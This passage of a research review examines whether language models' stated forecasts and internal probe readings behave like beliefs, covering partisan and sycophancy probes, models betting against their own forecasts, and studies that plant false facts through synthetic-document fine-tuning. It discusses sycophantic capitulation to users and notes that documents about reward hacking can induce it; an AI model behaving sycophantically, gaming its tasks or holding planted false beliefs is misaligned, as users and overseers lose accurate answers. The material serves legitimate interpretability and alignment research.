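Researchers have also looked in activations for dispositions that can affect forecasts. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of about 0.94. Because each tweet was labelled with its author's party, the probe detects partisan writing, which a model with no political lean could also recognise.

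Tam then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. The model called Medicare for All equitable and effective when pushed towards the Democratic end, and a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed towards the Republican end. So the direction can affect what the model writes, though not always as expected, since both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that similar interventions shifted the model's questionnaire answers in several languages.

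In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions on 84 prompts. Scores along the same direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 after post-training. Almost all the post-trained scores were on the Republican side of zero, yet the text was balanced, so we can't infer the model's political lean from the sign of a probe's score. The base model's scores are even harder to interpret because Tam trained the probe on the post-trained version. Asking for an election forecast while pushing the activations each way along this direction would show whether it affects predictions about voters.

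Results for sycophancy depend on when researchers read the activations. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, read them after the model had replied to a user who objected. Their probes separated sycophantic replies from others with AUROCs of at least 0.91. A probe trained on false factual claims also worked on opinions in Gemma 3 12B (0.91), but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B (0.61). Because the replies already contained the agreement when the activations were read, the probes may have detected the words. The researchers also made replies more or less sycophantic by changing activations, which is better evidence of an internal cause.

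In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tried to predict whether a model would give in to a user's objection from its activations just before its second answer. With 52 examples from 13 questions, one direction seemed to predict this well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the score fell to 0.53 on questions left out of training. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, so some direction could separate almost any 52 examples. With more data, the best results were 0.58 and 0.55 in the two models, far below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable signal. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected, so it could find a signal when there was one. Both models were small, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for sycophancy in other parts of the network.

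There is less work on optimism. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found the main axis along which Qwen2.5-14B's activations varied as it supported or opposed 175 value statements. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.96 with how positive the model judged words to be, and at 0.995 with an axis separating true from false statements about alphabetical order. Shifting the activations along this axis also changed the model's written reasoning. In one example, it justified a wrong answer by claiming that "i" comes before "h".

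If a model represents "good" and "true" along nearly the same axis in its activations, it might assign higher probabilities to welcome outcomes. But the axis may only represent that the model is about to answer affirmatively, since "support", "positive" and "true" are all affirmative answers. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could shift the activations along the axis and ask separately how likely success and failure are. Only a shift towards agreement should raise both probabilities. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on states in models that resemble good and bad feelings, found that none of the papers it assessed had tested whether such states bias judgments.

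### Controls for a forecasting probe

In the takeover example, researchers could train two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the answer is correct and the other to predict the probability the model will state. Suppose the first gives 60% and the second 80%. If the model's later choices, such as whether to search for more news, fit 60% better, that would be some evidence that the model uses the lower estimate. If they fit 80% better, the first probe has probably just corrected the model's mistakes.

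In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes for accuracy and stated confidence on factual and mathematical questions. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't express it in its stated confidence. This conclusion has the same problem as the forecasting study, because the accuracy probe was trained using the correct answers. The two probes also used different prompts. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by another method, the directions partly aligned if the model only rated its confidence, but were opposed if it also solved the problem.

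Testing a probe on new topics would show whether it has learned more than a correction for familiar mistakes. Sarfati and colleagues found that their probe's expected calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, although the probe remained better calibrated than the stated probabilities. A harder test would use topics where the model is underconfident, because a probe that had only learned to lower high probabilities would make those forecasts worse.

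Finally, researchers can change the activations and see whether the forecast changes too. Miao and Ungar pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the confidence direction on mathematics questions, which moved its average stated confidence from 18% to 86%. The direction clearly affects the number the model writes, but this doesn't show that it affects the model's view of the problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests whether confidence is already present just after an answer, before the model processes the request for a rating. If confidence formed only in response to that request, the stated number would be a poor candidate for a belief.

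Van Adrichem and colleagues swapped activations to change a verb's tense. Researchers could test forecasts similarly by copying activations from a prompt with an important article into the same prompt without it. If the copied part raised the probe's estimate from 50% to 65%, the stated forecast should rise by about as much, and copying an equally large random part of the activations should have little effect. If the forecast didn't move, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't use when it forecasts.

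## Whether stated probabilities behave like beliefs

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its forecasts, and a model can likewise state a forecast that it doesn't use in its decisions. Such a forecast hardly deserves to count as a belief. Two tests of whether models act on their stated probabilities seem to disagree. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often bet against their own forecasts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a newer model's decisions are easy to predict from the probabilities it states.

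### Four premises

The argument that an elicited forecast expresses a belief rests on four premises:

1. The model gives about the same probability when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.
2. The probability fits the model's answers to related questions.
3. New evidence moves the probability in the right direction and by a reasonable amount.
4. The probability helps to predict what the model does.

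None of the four premises requires the forecast to be right, because beliefs can be false. A model that overestimates every startup's chances by 10 percentage points could satisfy all four. Atwell and colleagues don't need them, because they use "belief" only for the probabilities in a model's answers.

Earlier experiments gave mixed support for the first three premises. Changing the speaker or the chart shifted some forecasts, the stated probabilities of success and failure often didn't sum to 100%, and giving models news sometimes made their forecasts worse. Good calibration isn't enough to show that stated probabilities behave like beliefs. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that apparently well-calibrated models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

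People also fail such tests and are still taken to have beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths found that a model's repeated judgments of one event vary most in the middle of the scale, as people's do. This fits their account, in which each judgment is based on a small sample. If a judgment were based on ten draws, its standard deviation would be 16 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and 7 points for one with a 5% chance. A model's answers could therefore vary a lot around a stable estimate. Yamin and colleagues add, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. The first three premises can fail by degrees, but a stated probability with no connection to the model's decisions would not function as a belief.

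### What philosophers require

Keeling and Street, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), argue that researchers who call a model 70% confident usually mean it literally. They consider it plausible, but not established, that models have degrees of confidence. They warn that the usual ways of measuring confidence may not track it even if it exists. But researchers can test a measurement without first settling what confidence is. If several ways of asking give similar answers, and together predict what the model does next, they are probably measuring something real.

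Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for a belief representation inside a model: accuracy (it generally matches the facts), coherence (it gives compatible values to related statements), uniformity (it works the same way across topics) and use (it affects what the model does). They argue that no single standard is enough. For instance, the probe that learned how often regulators approve takeovers could be accurate even if the model never used that figure.

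When a model's forecasts are biased, accuracy is an awkward test of whether an internal representation captures its beliefs, because the model might believe its inflated estimates. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking the representation's accuracy on ordinary facts and then applying it to the forecasts. A more basic objection is that a model might behave as if it had a belief without storing the belief in any single place.

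Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational, a view Smolin and Wilder quote from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. This makes belief testable from behaviour alone, but the criterion may be too broad. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of two friends playing a game in which one of them is the Ruthless Queen. We can predict the queen's behaviour efficiently only by referring to what she believes and wants, even though she doesn't exist. The paper allows that an interpretationist may still have grounds to deny that she has a mind.

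### Forecasts made in character

A common objection to reading a model's forecasts as its beliefs is that they belong to a character the model is playing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters because it has learned from text by all kinds of people. According to the paper, the helpful assistant is one of these characters, and there is no truer voice behind it. On this view, a 70% forecast for a startup is what such an assistant would say, and any optimism in it belongs to the character. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) adds that the model is playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one fixed character.

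Researchers can test the second version. Suppose that in 60% of runs the model plays an optimist who gives a startup an 80% chance of succeeding, and in the other 40% it plays a sceptic who gives it 30%. The forecasts would average 60%, but each run would answer either 80% or 30%. Runs that answered 80% would also be more likely to recommend investing.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then drew several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities. Answers that followed the same reasoning as a decision also predicted it better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Smolin and Wilder take this as evidence that a model's beliefs develop as it reasons, so one model can reach different beliefs in two runs.

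The same pattern would appear if the model were adopting characters, because each piece of reasoning could establish an optimist or a sceptic. Asking an unrelated second question in the same conversation could distinguish between the two explanations. If the model has adopted an optimistic character while reasoning about a startup, its forecast for a football match should be more optimistic too. If it has only reached a conclusion about the startup, the football forecast should not change.

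The best reply to the role-playing view is that the difference between playing an agent and being one may not matter once a model can act. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction starts to look moot when the model can send emails or use other tools. If post-training makes one character appear in nearly every conversation, and its optimism persists across questions and wordings, that optimism is a disposition by the definition used so far. The role-playing view still limits how far a result generalizes. Kozlowski and colleagues found that assigning a political role could reverse a truth probe's output, so the same model may forecast differently in another role than it does as the default assistant.

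### Betting against a stated forecast

In a paper first titled *Incoherent Beliefs and Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, on Metaculus questions that had opened after the models' training cutoffs. They measured each model's forecast both from a written percentage and from the probabilities of its answer tokens. In another prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market price, and told it to maximise its expected gain and to bet in line with its beliefs.

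A bet counted as consistent if the model's own forecast implied it would be profitable. No model bet consistently more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. Each model's choices hardly changed when Pal and colleagues altered the instructions to reward caution, so the inconsistency wasn't random.

A model can reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market price, but this doesn't easily explain the wrong bets. Suppose a model states 70% and then learns that the price implies 40%. If it weights both numbers equally, its new estimate is 55%, which is still above the price, so it should still bet on yes. The same is true of any weighted average that gives some weight to the model's original estimate.

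A misunderstanding of the task could explain more of the mismatch between models' bets and their stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance, and a yes contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, costs 10 cents. Spending $100 on yes buys 1,000 contracts, worth $300 on average. Spending $100 on no, at 90 cents each, buys 111 contracts, worth $78 on average. Yes is the better bet, even though the model thinks the event probably won't happen. A model that backed the more likely outcome would bet on no, and the instruction to bet in line with its beliefs might encourage this.

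A model that hedges and also backs whichever outcome it considers likelier could bet wrongly most of the time. If the market price is 5% and the model states 20%, it should bet on yes but would back no. If the price is 95% and the model states 80%, it should bet on no but would back yes. Pal and colleagues checked that the models understood betting by asking them to bet on a fair coin at a price of 25% or 75%. Every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side each time, but the check could not reveal this habit because a fair coin has no likelier side. Looking only at questions where the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50% would be more informative, because there the outcome the model considers likelier is also the one it should bet on.

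Their other two experiments avoid this problem because they require no calculation. In the first, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model would search more often when it had stated low confidence. Most models did so to some extent, but the relation was far from perfect, and for Mistral's written percentages it was close to zero. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was the most likely to keep answers it was confident in and give up those it doubted, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

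Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency is largely separate from calibration, because the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17. That figure is very uncertain, since each comparison included at most seven models. They also report that confidence measured from repeated answers predicted behaviour better than written percentages did. But they used repeated answers only in the user-challenge experiment, with the open models, and written percentages only in the other two experiments, so the difference could come from the tasks.

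One result suggests that asking a model to state its confidence may change its behavior as well as measure its confidence. When the open models had to give a percentage confidence with their first answer, their later responses to the user became more consistent with the confidence measured from repeated answers.

### Predicting decisions from probabilities

Smolin and Wilder asked the weaker question of whether one number per case explains a model's answers to many different prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, three asking how likely the outcome was and 13 asking for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

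They then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, and that the model's decisions follow

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

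A single written probability did almost as well as all the other answers together. In the best models, it retained over 90% of the predictive power above chance. For example, if all the answers together ordered 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, one probability would order at least 86% correctly. This helps people who study forecasts, because a written percentage is usually the only measurement they have.

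The formula lets each prompt have its own α and β, so a model can pass while disobeying its instructions. For example, a model told to act whenever the chance is above 20% might act only above 35%. Its decisions would still follow its estimates, but its threshold would differ from the one it was given. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Reluctance to bet on unlikely outcomes would have this effect, and could also explain the bets Pal and colleagues observed. The strongest models mostly acted at the probability the prompt specified. Their decisions also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder estimated one α and one β from two areas and applied them to the third.

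The two studies are therefore compatible. They tested different models, and Pal and colleagues' betting test required a forecast to be on the correct side of a price, while Smolin and Wilder's main test required only the correct order. Other experiments fit this distinction between order and value. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence and then decide whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the penalty for mistakes was high. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. A model that answers whenever it is more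 than 60% sure uses its confidence to choose which questions to answer but ignores the penalty.

Predictable decisions are still weaker evidence of belief than they seem. An elderly patient with diabetes should get higher answers on all 16 prompts, even if the model works out each answer separately and has no single estimate behind them. As with probes, a second model would be a useful control. If its answers predicted GPT-5.6's decisions equally well, the link between answers and decisions would come from the patient's record, not GPT-5.6's own belief. The reasoning experiment partly addresses this objection, because the case stayed the same and only the reasoning differed.

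The same approach could show whether an optimistic forecast reflects a belief or only an optimistic tone. Researchers could ask a model for a startup's chance of success, and separately ask whether the founder should pay for insurance against failure at various prices. A model that expected success would advise against insurance at some prices a neutral forecaster would accept. The recommendations in Cho and Koshiyama's study reversed the sign of most models' scores, but they can't answer this question because no stated payoffs connected them to the probabilities.

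### Planting a false fact

In all of these experiments, nobody knows in advance what the model believes. Researchers can get around this by planting a belief themselves and checking whether their tests detect it. For *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote a detailed description of a world in which some false claim is true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model turned the description into about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents as if they were ordinary training text.

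One study counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. By this standard, models believed most of the claims planted through training, but they acted on some only in certain contexts. For example, after training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when the prompt described both laws and asked which was true, it correctly chose the inverse square law.

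In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 planted claims more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news events and others, such as cubic gravity, contradicted basic science. They compared training the model on documents with putting the claim in the system prompt and with directly editing a few of the model's weights.

| Test | Claim in the prompt | Direct edit of weights | Training on documents |
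|---|---|---|---|
| Affects related tasks and estimates | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly |
| Survives challenge | Often not | Seldom | Mostly |
| Looks true to an ordinary truth probe | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly |

The related tasks did not mention the claim. For the cake example, a model might write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's annual maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the claim, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept affirming the claim, and letting one of them reason longer made little difference. Claims that contradicted basic science did worse on most tests.

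The prompt column checks for false positives. A claim in the prompt affected estimates and truth probes much as a trained one did, and only the challenges clearly separated the two. An unusual forecast is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief if nobody has seen the full prompt or challenged the answer. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, concludes that measurement is the main problem in this work. It attributes this to models having loose collections of belief-like tendencies instead of beliefs that are easy to check.

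Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 claims they had not planted. They held out each of the 60 claims in turn, trained a probe to separate true from false on the rest, and tested it on the held-out claim. The probe labeled most of the planted falsehoods false, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims labeled false, since the probe may have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

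### What planted facts say about forecasts

These experiments come closest to checking whether forecasts can be read as evidence about a model. Researchers introduce a known cause by training a model, ask it indirect questions, and see whether the cause can be inferred from its answers. The original model serves as a matched checkpoint, so any systematic difference between the two models' answers must come from the training.

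The bakery example shows what it would take to infer a cause from numbers. Suppose a bakery's energy bill is proportional to how far its ovens are above a room temperature of 70°F. Raising them from 350°F to 450°F would increase the bill by 36%. If the original model's estimates average $10,000, the trained model's should average about $13,600. A single estimate couldn't show this difference, because such rough estimates might easily vary by a factor of two between runs. With about 90 estimates from each version, the difference would be around three standard errors.

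Slocum and colleagues knew which claim had been planted, so they did not have to find an unknown cause in this way. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Their results show that a planted claim affects estimates, but not that someone unaware of the claim could have identified it. In a blind test, investigators would receive forecasts from several trained and untrained models and try to identify which models had changed, and how.

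*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* comes closer to forecasting. In its example, a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 should assign a higher probability to publishers updating astronomy textbooks in 2026. The study measured such changes with probes instead of stated forecasts. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs moved as expected, but unrelated ones moved too. In a model with 8 billion, the unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the related ones didn't always move much. An investigator who saw only the smaller model's forecasts might infer a much broader change than the one the researchers had planted.

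The training may also make a model unlike the ones people use. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked the same questions repeatedly and found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves, while models with narrow additional training often did. A method that works on a narrowly trained model might fail on an ordinary one, whose leanings developed gradually from large amounts of text. Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data, partly because their models otherwise tended to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

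### Planting a tilt

An isolated fact is also a poor stand-in for optimism, which isn't about any particular subject. Optimism would have to raise the forecasts for a surgery, an election and a shop opening, each by an amount that depends on the evidence. Some earlier experiments changed something broader than a fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues used further training to shift the year a model gave as the present, and Gao and colleagues used it to stop a model from extrapolating stock returns.

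Researchers have planted general attitudes too, though not to see whether forecasts reveal them. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), documents about how a model should behave changed which values it acquired from identical later training. But in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to cheat on its tasks could make it cheat more or less. A researcher who trained a model on articles about AI optimism would therefore first have to check which way its forecasts had moved.

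A full test of the method would use three copies of one model. One would be trained on forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high for welcome events and 10 points too low for unwelcome ones. Another would be trained on forecasts 10 points too high for whatever outcome the question named, and the third on accurate forecasts. Investigators who didn't know which copy was which would then ask each one about welcome and unwelcome events on new topics, requesting both the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't.

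OptimismBench's Skew should flag only the second copy, and comparing welcome with unwelcome events should flag only the first. If investigators could not tell the copies apart with these methods, they would have little reason to trust them on a model whose tilt nobody planted. If the methods worked, the experiment would show how small a tilt they can detect and how often they wrongly find one in the accurate copy. The insurance question could then show whether the optimistic copy had learned to expect good outcomes or only to write higher numbers.
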